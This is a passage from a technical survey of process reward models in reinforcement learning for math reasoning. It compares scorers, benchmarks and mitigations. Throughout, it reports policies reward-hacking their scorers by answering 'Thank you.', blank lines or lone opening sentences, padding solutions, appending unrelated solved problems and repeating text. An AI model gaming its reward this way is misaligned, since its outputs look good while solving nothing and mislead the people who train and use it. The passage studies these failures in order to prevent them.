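Most of these failures began when a scorer gave a high score to text that solved nothing. The policies that produced "Thank you." were trained on one of the most accurate scorers then available, which is evidence against the argument that a more accurate scorer would have judged empty steps correctly and so prevented the collapse.

### Choosing solutions and training a policy

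Before Cheng and colleagues used their scorer to train a policy, it led on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors. It also chose well among 1,024 solutions to each problem. On MATH, its choices were 62.6% accurate, compared with 42.4% for a single try. Another group's scorer reached 58.1% on the same solutions, but did slightly better on the easier GSM8K problems, with 93.0% against 91.6%.

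A fixed model wrote those solutions, so overrating an odd reply has no effect unless the model happens to write it. In training, the scores change what the policy writes, and each time the scorer overrates a reply, the policy becomes more likely to write it again.

Suppose a model writes a polite non-answer once in 100,000 tries, and the scorer rates it above every real solution. If the scorer picks from 1,024 solutions to each problem, the non-answer appears on about 1% of problems and lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. Now suppose the same model is trained on the scorer's ratings. Cheng and colleagues drew 512 solutions per training step, or about 138,000 over the 270 steps before their training collapsed. Even at its starting rate, the non-answer would appear once or twice in that time, and each appearance would make the next one more likely.

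Majority voting shows the same gap without any scorer. In the comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team, a majority vote chose correct solutions more often than any scorer the team trained. *ScalePRM* tested the vote as a reward. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward if its answer matched the most common one. For about 150 training steps, this worked nearly as well as checking against the known answer. Then accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

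Even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if its rewards for the policy's replies vary too little, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* If a right solution scores 0.51 and a wrong one 0.50, the ranking is perfect, but the advantages are tiny. A reward model that makes more mistakes but spreads its rewards more widely can train the policy faster. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

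Their result is about slow learning, not directly about collapse. But a wide spread of rewards can also make a model learn bad behavior faster, because a large gap between the reward for "Thank you." and the reward for a failed attempt lets a few samples shift the policy.

### What the accuracy tests measure

The argument also depends on the assumption that a scorer that is better at finding mistakes will be better at recognizing empty steps. Comparing results on two benchmarks gives a rough check of this. ProcessBench tests how well a scorer finds the first mistake, and the simplicity category of PRMBench tests how well it detects redundant and circular steps. Cheng and colleagues list both results for their own scorer, PURE-PRM-7B, and for several others. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives both for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a later scorer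 from the Qwen team.

| Scorer | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 47.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 52.1 |
| PURE-PRM-7B | 57.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.0 | 52.1 |

The last three scorers differ by more than 16 points at finding mistakes but are level on simplicity. The scorer with the best simplicity score has a mediocre F1. Six scorers are too few to establish a pattern, and redundancy is not quite the same as emptiness. Still, the table shows no sign that progress on ProcessBench has made scorers better at detecting steps that are harmless but useless.

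Training results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is the most accurate scorer in the table, yet in experiments by Tiwari and colleagues it was the one whose policy learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The test was harsh because the reward was the lowest step score and the small policy almost never solved an AIME problem. But policies often face problems beyond their ability during training, and here a scorer with an F1 of 73 did not prevent the collapse.

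Tiwari and colleagues trained a second policy on a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer from the Skywork series, and this policy wrote elaborate, flawed solutions instead of empty ones. To find out what it had learned, they had another model reword its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training it had been 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from wording that happened to score well. The lack of empty replies may be related to the high simplicity score of the larger Skywork scorer, but the aggregation rule may explain it just as well, because the reward in this run was the score of the last step.

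### Two scorers trained on the same solutions

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test of the scorer in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two scorers from the same base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same solutions from PRM800K. The supervised scorer learned from the human labels, while the unsupervised scorer learned from probabilities that the base model assigns, without labels or known answers.

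To obtain these probabilities, a program places a plus or minus sign after each step and reads the probability the base model assigns to that sign. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the probabilities of a plus sign after them are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, given plus signs after all earlier steps. The probability that the first mistake is in step 2 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The probability that there is no mistake is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.11.

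The full method puts about 13 solutions in one text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the scorer to pick error positions that are jointly likely under the base model. This stage was also prone to reward hacking, because the base model gave high probability to labeling every solution the same way, for example as free of mistakes. The researchers added a penalty that takes effect when more than about three quarters of a batch falls at such extremes.

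The unsupervised scorer is mediocre at finding mistakes. Its F1 on ProcessBench averages about 48, compared with 37 for the base model judging one solution at a time and 57.5 for the scorer of Cheng and colleagues. When choosing among eight solutions, it picked a correct one 60.1% of the time over three benchmarks, and the supervised scorer did so 60.0% of the time. Eight published scorers fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, including the Math-Shepherd scorer, which has an F1 of 31.5, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has an F1 of 73. A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. Anyone selecting a scorer by this test would therefore have had almost no reason to prefer one over another.

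Gadetsky and colleagues then trained policies with the PURE software and its minimum rule, using the same three starting models as Cheng and colleagues. They repeated each run with three random seeds, training for up to 532 steps. The table shows their average results on three benchmarks.

| Policy | Success reward | Supervised scorer | Unsupervised scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed too early to test | 48.6 (last version before collapse) |
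| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed too early to test | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8 (last version before collapse) | 47.3 |

With the supervised scorer, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at around step 30 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B before step 50. The smallest policy lasted several hundred steps. All of them eventually produced empty or nearly empty replies, often just a blank line, which received a reward of about 0.65, well below the top score. The average reward still jumped when these replies replaced genuine solutions, so the solutions must have been scoring lower. In one run the policy later began continuing the instructions in the prompt, with sentences such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly".

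With the unsupervised scorer, both mathematics-specialized policies completed training with no sign of collapse, even though the reward used no checked answers. Qwen2.5-7B failed at around step 100, but in a milder way, writing one sensible opening sentence and then stopping. When asked for the constant c in the equation of a parabola through two given points, it wrote only that one could start from the fact that both points lie on the curve. Such openings scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in the replies the paper prints.

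Those scores are hard to call mistakes. Each printed opening is true and a reasonable way to begin, so a scorer that judged every step correctly would give it full marks. Under the minimum rule, a correct first sentence alone then earns as much as a correct solution, with less risk. The argument for accuracy therefore fails here, but it remains plausible for the blank line that scored 0.65, which is not a correct step in a proof.

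### Swapping the labels

The supervised and unsupervised scorers differ in both their labels and their training method. The supervised scorer was trained by ordinary fine-tuning on fixed labels, and the unsupervised one by reinforcement learning. To separate these effects, Gadetsky and colleagues had the unsupervised scorer label the PRM800K solutions, then fine-tuned a third scorer on those labels in the same way as the supervised scorer, so that the two differed only in their labels.

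A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained on the third scorer still exploited the reward, but it wrote a complete solution as one long step instead of giving blank replies. The researchers conclude that the type of failure comes mainly from the pattern of labels, not the training procedure.

The experiment supports this for blank replies, at least with this one policy, but it explains less about the milder failures. Gadetsky and colleagues group the policy's two kinds of one-step reply together, as the second of the three failure types that Cheng and colleagues described. But the policy stopped after an opening sentence when trained on the unsupervised scorer, while in the printed example for the third scorer it correctly found that 4 is the largest whole number n for which 1/3 + n/7 is less than 1. A user would care a great deal about that difference, and the labels alone do not explain it, because both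 scorers reflect the same labels.

The experiment also doesn't show what about the human labels leads to blank replies. Few solutions in PRM800K can have contained a blank step, so the scorer probably didn't learn directly from the labels that blank steps are good. It may instead default to the most common label in its training data when given text that carries no information. In PRM800K, that label is the favorable one, but this explanation is a guess, and Gadetsky and colleagues leave the cause open.

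### Accepting fewer wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues measured this imbalance in PRM800K, where 73.1% of the steps are labeled correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are correct. Failed solutions usually contain several correct steps before the first mistake, so they also add positive labels to the data. A scorer that learns from such data to judge each step separately tends to accept too many steps. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the incorrect ones.

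They show what such errors do when a scorer chooses among many solutions. Assume that the scorer only accepts or rejects, that it accepts every correct solution, and that a program picks one of the accepted solutions at random. If a share p of all solutions is correct and the scorer accepts a wrong solution with probability α, then with enough solutions the chance of picking a correct one approaches

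p / (p + (1 − p)α)

Let p be 0.3. If the scorer accepts 69.3% of wrong solutions, the chance can't rise above 38%, no matter how many solutions the model writes. If it accepts 47.1%, the limit is 48%. (Both rates come from tests on single steps, so this only illustrates the formula.)

Agrawal and colleagues add that rejecting correct solutions merely slows the approach to the limit. That holds when the scorer accepts no wrong solutions at all. Otherwise, rejecting correct ones leaves a larger share of wrong ones among those accepted. If the scorer rejects correct solutions with probability β, the limit becomes

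p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

which falls as β rises.

The formula also treats p and α as fixed, which is reasonable when choosing among responses but not during training. As the policy shifts toward wrong text that the scorer accepts, α rises. Once the policy answers only "Thank you.", the scorer accepts every wrong reply and p is zero. A scorer with a low average error rate on a benchmark can still fail in training if the policy finds one of its errors and repeats it.

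To reduce the number of wrong steps a scorer accepts, Agrawal and colleagues propose a training method called PRISM. It presents two candidates for the next step after the same partial solution, one good and one bad, with scores r⁺ and r⁻. Training minimizes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the good step's score rises above the bad one's, so training works on the ranking of the two steps instead of on each score separately.

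The labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers created more by using a later step from the same solution as the bad candidate. In the solution of a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a bad next step if the simplifications leading to it are still missing. This brought the total to about 220,000. They then dropped the hardest pairs and trained on the rest, moving from easy to difficult.

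Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the method lowered the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. With both changes in the formula and p still at 0.3, the limit rises from 37% to 44%. The additional rejections cancel about a quarter of the gain from accepting fewer wrong steps.

PRISM's bad candidates were steps that were wrong or came too soon, and the paper mentions no empty steps among them, such as headings, pleasantries or blank lines. Two features of the method might even make empty steps harder to catch. At the start of a solution, the good candidate is often a restatement or a plan, and the bad one may be a real calculation from later in the solution, so the scorer could learn to prefer the blander text. The method also discards any pair that the scorer currently ranks the wrong way round, so if the scorer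 preferred an empty step to a useful one, that pair would drop out of training.

The simplicity score on PRMBench rose from 52.1 to 59.7 by the last stage of training. Most of the gain came from circular reasoning, where the score rose by 11 points, compared with about 4 for redundancy. Average F1 on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first mistake, slipped from 73 to about 72 over the first three of the four stages. The model therefore improved on redundant and circular steps without improving overall at finding first mistakes, which again suggests that these are separate abilities.

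Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each scorer. Accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the original scorer, and on 500 MATH problems it was 15.8% and 14.2%. Results on two harder benchmarks were slightly lower. The comparison favors PRISM, but it does not include the policy's accuracy before training, so it is unclear whether either scorer improved the policy or one only reduced its accuracy less. Agrawal and colleagues also do not report whether the original scorer led to empty replies, as it had for Tiwari and colleagues.

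### Scorers that write out their judgments

All the scorers so far output a number for each step. Cheng and colleagues hoped a scorer that writes its judgment in words would be harder to exploit, because it can read the whole reply and work through a calculation before deciding whether a step is right.

The *ScalePRM* experiments tested scorers of this kind. To create training labels, a 32-billion-parameter model checked every solution 16 times without access to the known answer, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. When the researchers labeled 788 steps by hand, they agreed with the majority vote on 89% and with a single check on 76%.

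They used these labels to train two step-by-step scorers with 14 billion parameters each. One writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The other explains its reasoning before each judgment. The scorer without explanations had the higher F1 on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but training with the scorer that explains its reasoning produced the better policy. With the final verdict as the reward, that policy averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the policy trained with the other scorer.

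Neither scorer was safe without the format rules. The policy learned to append a solved problem to its replies, which brought its reward to the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. In one printed reply, the task is to find how long a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop, and the correct answer is 204 minutes. The policy works out her speed, gives 2.5 as the answer, and then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −1/2, which is not part of the task. The scorer gives the whole reply full marks.

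Unlike "Thank you," this reply contains plenty of real mathematics, but for the wrong problem. Evaluating the whole reply may have prevented empty answers, since these early runs had no rule against them and the policy exploited the scorer in a different way. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the policy on 113,000 fully worked solutions, which would have made empty replies very rare. Written verdicts also do not always prevent empty text, since Zhao and colleagues trained a policy under a language-model judge and it collapsed to short opening phrases.

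Explanations did not prevent padding either. *ScalePRM* prints two solutions from the run in which step scores made up 40% of the reward. Both solve the same problem, which asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and both reach the right answer, 70. The solution from training step 80 has 19 steps, and the one from training step 270 has 39. The longer one begins by saying that one must understand the problem and the notation, then spends two steps explaining that 17 and 97 are numbers in base b.

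These extra steps are true, so a careful scorer would not mark them as incorrect. They also reduce the penalty for real mistakes. The longer solution lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, and removes it two steps later. If the scorer catches this, the penalty is 0.4 ÷ 39, or about 0.01. In a 19-step solution, it would be about twice as large.

Length also made the scorer less accurate. The researchers tried a method that ignores a step during training if the scorer's judgment of that step conflicts with the verdict on the whole solution. Under this method, the policy produced longer and longer solutions, and the scorer marked fewer of their steps as incorrect. A benchmark figure such as 65.7 describes a scorer on solutions of ordinary length, but in this run the policy moved to longer solutions, on which the scorer performed worse.

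Formatting rules stopped the policy from appending problems to its replies. A reply received no reward unless it contained exactly one answer section and one marked final answer, with no text after the answer. A short program can check these rules without evaluating the mathematics. With the rules in place, training on the scorer with explanations raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 47.4%. The policy outperformed the success-reward policy on all six benchmarks, so its advantage does not depend on a single benchmark. As a control, the researchers rewarded replies at random, and accuracy did not change.

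A better scorer did help once the rules had closed the easiest loophole. Under the same rules, it produced a gain of more than three points over the other scorer. But training with the better scorer and no rules could still reduce a policy's accuracy to almost zero.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest continually retraining the scorer on what the policy currently writes. *ScalePRM* proposes this for future work, and *rePIRL* already trains the scorer and policy together. Retraining could plausibly deal with blank lines and other text that was missing from the scorer's training data. It would help less with a correct opening sentence that doesn't advance the solution. If labels are based only on whether a step is correct, that sentence will still be labeled correct.

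## Whether checking the final answer keeps training on course

The policy that wrote "Understand pattern." already received a reward for correct final answers. If the printed solution came from a run with the weights Gao and colleagues state, a correct answer earned as much reward as 25 steps like the lone symbol, or 42 steps like "ready." The printed solution had more than 140 steps. Step rewards can therefore outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

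### What a correct answer was worth

Before training, the policy solved 16.79% of MATH problems with sampling. On such problems, the success reward averaged 5 × 0.1679 = 0.84 per solution, which is less than a single heading at 0.98. Training on the success reward alone raised accuracy to 27.05%, adding 0.51 to that average. The policy could gain as much by writing four more steps like "nothing." (The training questions were different, so the exact figures there would differ too.)

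The policy could have earned both rewards by solving the problem and padding the solution. Training probably didn't produce this behavior because returns had come to depend so heavily on length. If one solution has 40 more steps than another and steps average 0.5 points each, their returns differ by 20 points. Differences that large make the 5 points for a correct answer hard to detect.

Raising the weight on success only increases the number of steps needed to match the reward for a correct answer. With a weight of 50, about 51 headings would be enough, and this policy wrote far more steps than that. Enough extra steps can always outweigh a correct answer unless the total step reward is capped, as it is at 1 under Delta.

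### Answers for a tenth of the problems

Cheng and colleagues tested answer checking on a much smaller scale. They supplied known answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems, chosen at random, and added 1 to the reward when the policy got one of these right. Under the sum rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25 with or without the answers. Under the minimum rule, training remained stable and produced the group's best model, which averaged 53.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for step scores alone and 48.3 for the success reward alone.

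Most of that gain comes from one 40-problem test, the 2023 AMC, an American math competition. The mixed-reward model scored 82.5% on it and the other two scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. Over the remaining four benchmarks, the three models average 46.0, 45.4 and 45.3. The five scores listed for the model trained on step scores alone average 48.3, not the reported 49.3, so one of these figures must be a misprint.

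Gadetsky and colleagues also tried this mixture, with the same share of answers, when they compared scorers. The table compares the two studies on the three benchmarks both used.

| Policy | Scorer | Step scores alone | With answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PURE-PRM-7B | 51.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PURE-PRM-7B | 54.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PURE-PRM-7B | 46.0 | 48.3 |
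| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | Collapsed too early to test | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised | Collapsed too early to test | Collapsed too early to test |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsupervised | 48.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Unsupervised | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unsupervised | 47.3 | 47.2 |

The first three rows are from Cheng and colleagues. Checking final answers improved two of their three policies by about two points. It made almost no difference with the unsupervised scorer, and every policy trained with the supervised scorer eventually collapsed anyway. The clearest benefit in the later study, though small, was that Qwen2.5-7B lasted long enough in two of three runs to yield a usable version, which it had not done with the supervised scorer alone. In one run, the smallest policy collapsed earlier with answer checking than without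 it.

Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, while Gadetsky and colleagues report the last usable one, which probably lowers their accuracy figures but can't explain the collapses. Cheng and colleagues also used half the learning rate for step scores alone that they used for the mixture, so their comparison changes both the reward and the learning rate. But both groups trained the mixture at the same rate, so the learning rate doesn't explain why the mixture worked in one study and failed in the other. The scorers are a likelier cause, although neither group tested the other's. The two scorers had different base models, and only the one from Cheng and colleagues could give negative scores.

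A rough calculation suggests that the safeguard was weak in both studies. The policy cannot distinguish problems with known answers from the rest, so giving up lowers its average reward by at most 0.1 per reply. Suppose it solves 75% of the problems, and the lowest step score is 0.9 in its correct solutions and −0.5 in its wrong ones. Trying to solve the problems then earns an average of 0.55 from step scores and 0.075 from the answers, while "Thank you." might earn 0.97. For real attempts to earn as much, the answer check would need a weight of at least 0.56 if it covered every problem, or at least 5.6 if it covered a tenth of them. Gadetsky and colleagues also suggest changing the weights or checking more problems, but they didn't try either.

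With these invented figures, the mixture reduces the empty reply's reward advantage but doesn't eliminate it. If the same was true in the real runs, training collapse depended partly on whether the policy happened to produce such a reply.

### The collapse at step 365

In another run, Cheng and colleagues kept the answers for a tenth of the problems but doubled the step rewards. Qwen2.5-7B trained normally for 360 training steps, then its reward and accuracy both fell sharply within five more. This time the replies became longer.

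The researchers tracked how much each reply repeated itself and how often replies reached the 8,192-token limit. Wrong replies had been longer and more repetitive than correct ones for some time, without doing any harm. At step 361, highly repetitive replies began to appear among those marked correct. Training on each of these replies made its repetitive text more likely, and the policy became repetitive within a few updates.

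Some of the replies marked correct had also hit the length limit, so the answer must have appeared before the cutoff, with the repetition around or after it. A program that looks only for the answer accepts such a reply. The format rules in *ScalePRM*, which allow no text after the answer, might have rejected many of these replies.

Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive replies a reward of 0 instead of 1, but this hardly helped. Their repetition measure checked for identical stretches of text, and the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms. The process reward model did not detect this repetition either.

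They blame the repetitive replies that were marked correct. This explains how fast the collapse was, but not why such replies appeared. The doubled step rewards may have contributed. At the temperature used in training, the approximate minimum lets high-scoring extra steps raise the total a little, and doubling the rewards doubles that bonus. But this was a single run, so the timing may be partly due to chance.

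### Fading the step scores out

If step scores help early in training but do damage later, developers can remove them partway through. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers by calling software tools over many turns. One AI model scored each turn, and a program or a different AI model graded the finished edit.

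They ran 50 updates with each kind of reward. In one run, the turn scores kept a weight of 0.5 throughout. In another, the weight began to fall after update 20 and reached zero by update 30. The table gives results on 81 tasks from films the policy had not seen in training.

| Reward used in training | Overall score | Score on the longest task type | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
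| None (the original model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Final edit only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Final edit and turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Final edit and turn scores, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the grades for finished edits fell. The policy inspected footage and gathered evidence until it used up its allowance, often without delivering an edit. These turns had some content, unlike those containing only "nothing.", but many were redundant.

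The program compared each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn, so an extra turn earned nothing on average. The attempts still grew longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the turn scores encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage, which the policy then overused.

Fading out the turn scores kept much of their early benefit, but the evidence for this is limited. The researchers chose the fading interval after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, so someone with a new task would not know in advance when to start fading. Most of the improvement came from the longest task type, which involves sound and transitions and takes more than 60 turns. On the other three types, the faded run averaged 0.568 and the run without turn scores averaged 0.559. An AI judge supplied the entire final grade on the longest type, so the largest gain was also the one least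 based on a checked answer.

### Using the scorer only to find the first mistake

Changing the relative weights of the success reward and the step scores cannot help on a problem that the policy never solves. Every reply gets a success reward of zero, so the step scores alone determine which text becomes more likely. If "Thank you." scores higher than a failed attempt, the policy learns to write it instead of attempting hard problems, however large the reward for a correct answer.

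One way to limit this is to take less information from the scorer. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorer only to find the first mistake in a failed solution, which it takes to be the first step that scores below 0.8. A correct solution earns 1. In a failed solution, the part before the mistake earns 0.5 and everything from the mistake onward earns nothing. Raising a step's score from 0.81 to 0.98 therefore earns no extra reward.

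Suppose a policy writes four solutions of equal length. One is correct and the other three go wrong a third of the way through. The program subtracts the average reward per token to calculate the advantages.

| Reward | Correct solution | Failed solutions, before the mistake | Failed solutions, from the mistake on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First-mistake method | 0.625 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

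The success reward makes the correct opening steps of failed solutions less likely. The first-mistake method makes those steps slightly more likely and concentrates the penalty on the errors. It also gives the policy something to learn from when all four solutions fail.

Liu and colleagues argue that the correct opening steps of failed solutions are worth keeping. In a sample of 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. The comparison is uneven because they sampled 32 continuations from each opening, which allowed up to 1,024 extra attempts per problem.

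In the first version of the method, the program recognized steps by the marker "Step", as in the 2024 experiment, and the policy again began to split its work into many small steps. If a large step contains an error near its end, splitting it moves most of its text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues responded by leaving a stretch of text just before the mistake, as long as the question, unrewarded. This greatly reduced the number of steps.

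The same fix should stop very short empty replies from earning any reward. "Thank you." is shorter than almost any mathematics question, so none of it would be left to reward. A long run of headings could still earn 0.5 if the scorer found no mistake in it, but adding more headings could not raise the reward, and a correct answer would earn twice as much. These predictions follow from the rule, but the researchers did not test it on empty text.

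They compared their method with the success reward alone and with a reward that mixes in the average step score. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Policy | Success reward alone | Average step score mixed in | First-mistake method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Mixing in the average score hurt all three policies, while the first-mistake method helped them. The first-mistake method used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its scorer. When Tiwari and colleagues used the same scorer as the only reward, a policy ended up producing one stock sentence. Their policies and problems were different, but it seems a scorer that fails badly as the only reward can still be useful for a narrower job.

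### Comparing failures with failures

In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) keep the numerical scores but change what they are measured against. Their program averages each solution's step scores and deducts points when the scores fluctuate from step to step. For each question, it then subtracts the failed solutions' mean score from each failed solution's score. Correct solutions keep their full score and also receive the success reward.

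In one example, the task is to find the largest value of a fraction in four positive variables. The policy assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, about 0.81. The reasoning is tidy and scores 0.736. Failed solutions to that question average 0.643, so this one gets a bonus of 0.093, the difference between the two scores, instead of the full 0.736.

The subtraction reduces noise, but because the program applies it only to failed solutions, it also stops high scores on those solutions from raising the total probability of failing. This seems a better reason for the method than the one in the paper, which says that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. That would be true if the program subtracted the same amount from every solution.

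The method doesn't remove the incentive to give up on a hard problem. When every solution fails, the success part of the reward is zero for all of them, and an empty reply that scores 0.97 still scores higher than a real attempt. The researchers report no collapse into empty replies. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 74.9% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% for training on outcomes alone with twice as many samples per question. Both figures are averages over ten random seeds, so this comparison is more reliable than most of the others here.

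A stricter design gives no step reward when the final answer is wrong. Posterior GRPO, a method for training models to write code, rewards reasoning quality only when the final program is correct, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). An empty reply therefore earns nothing. But the quality reward also gives no guidance on problems the policy always fails, which is where Liu and colleagues most wanted it.

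### Learning step rewards from final answers

All of these designs use a scorer that stays fixed while the policy changes. PRIME, a method from 2025, trains the two together and uses no step labels. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME derives its step rewards from outcome labels alone. Its scorer is a second language model, and the reward for each token is

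r = β log [ π_φ(a | t) / π_ref(a | t) ]

where a is the token, t is the text before it, π_φ is the scorer and π_ref is a fixed reference model. Logarithms of probabilities add up along a text, so the token rewards sum to a single score for the whole reply. Training adjusts the scorer until this total predicts whether the answer is correct. The scorer can do that only by giving higher probability to tokens that tend to appear in correct replies, and this turns one label per reply into a reward for every token.

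Under this formula, a stock phrase gets zero reward if the scorer and the reference model find it equally likely, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Training can also correct errors in the rewards. According to the model page for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero*, each round updates the scorer on the policy's latest replies and their outcomes. If the policy began to write "Thank you.", the scorer would be trained on those replies as failures in the next update. The policy might still exploit an error for a few rounds, and the correction works only where the program can check the answer.

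PRIME's released model performs about as well as two models trained from the same base on success rewards. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, it averaged 48.9 over five benchmarks, and the other two averaged 48.3 and 48.0. The training data differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the step rewards.

PRIME also needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to other tasks by training the scorer on pairs of attempts, so that the better attempt gets the higher total score.

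*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from outcomes, but trains a scorer that reasons about a solution in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Only the last prediction earns a reward. The step labels should still improve if the scorer has to follow the steps to judge the result. That condition fails for solutions like "4 + 2 = 6", where the answer is right but the step is wrong. The scorer earns full reward for accepting such a solution, whatever it writes about the step.

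### The case for doing without step scores

A simpler response is to drop learned step scores and reward only correct answers. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Their success with rewards based on checkable answers made this approach a serious alternative for other groups.

In theory, step scores may also be partly redundant. Zhao and colleagues, in their video-editing paper, cite a 2025 proof by Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller that training on outcomes with groups of samples already contains an implicit process reward. Suppose the model samples eight solutions, four of them correct, and four of the eight share an opening. If three of the four with that opening are correct, three solutions make the opening more likely and one makes it less likely, so its probability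 rises overall. The outcomes of the model's own samples therefore provide an estimate of that step's value without a separate scorer.

The estimate requires enough solutions with shared text to average out chance differences in what follows. In a long solution, most of the text after the first few steps appears only once. If no sample is correct, training treats every opening the same. Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified tree of reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. They prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree under success rewards, but only in proportion to the depth under their own reward. The problem is idealized, but the result is consistent with the video-editing experiment, where turn scores helped most on the longest tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite other work from 2026 arguing that outcome rewards alone can suffice even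 for long tasks if the policy explores widely enough.

On accuracy, the evidence from 2026 moderately favors step scores when the rest of the reward constrains them. The first-mistake method gained between 1.4 and 1.9 points over success rewards, the comparison among failures gained about five on one benchmark, and *ScalePRM* gained 3.5 with written verdicts on whole solutions. In each case the method's inventors ran the comparison, using policies small enough to train repeatedly. The plain mixture of average step scores and success was less accurate than rewarding success alone.

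### Right answers by wrong methods

A reward for final answers also has a weakness, since it gives full credit to bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Gadetsky and colleagues mention this as a reason to score steps. Training can make such reasoning more common, just as it did with the headings.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so it earns more reward than reasoning that reaches the right option 15% of the time. The success reward then favors guessing until the policy's reasoning improves. Lucky guesses are rarer with open-ended answers, but a shortcut that works on a third of the problems will still spread if reasoning solves only a quarter of them.

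*VeriGate* describes outcome rewards as hard to hack "when the verifier is trustworthy". But a verifier can be completely reliable about the answer without checking the method at all.

Step scores can help here, as they did with Beth's cookies, if the scorer was trained to judge whether each step is valid. A scorer trained on whether later attempts succeed offers less protection, because shortcuts that lead to the right answer also get good labels.

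The benchmark results in this section cannot show whether step scores make reasoning sounder, because the mathematics tests grade only final answers. A policy that switched from guessing to sound reasoning might score the same as before, or lower. Researchers would also have to check the working in correct solutions.
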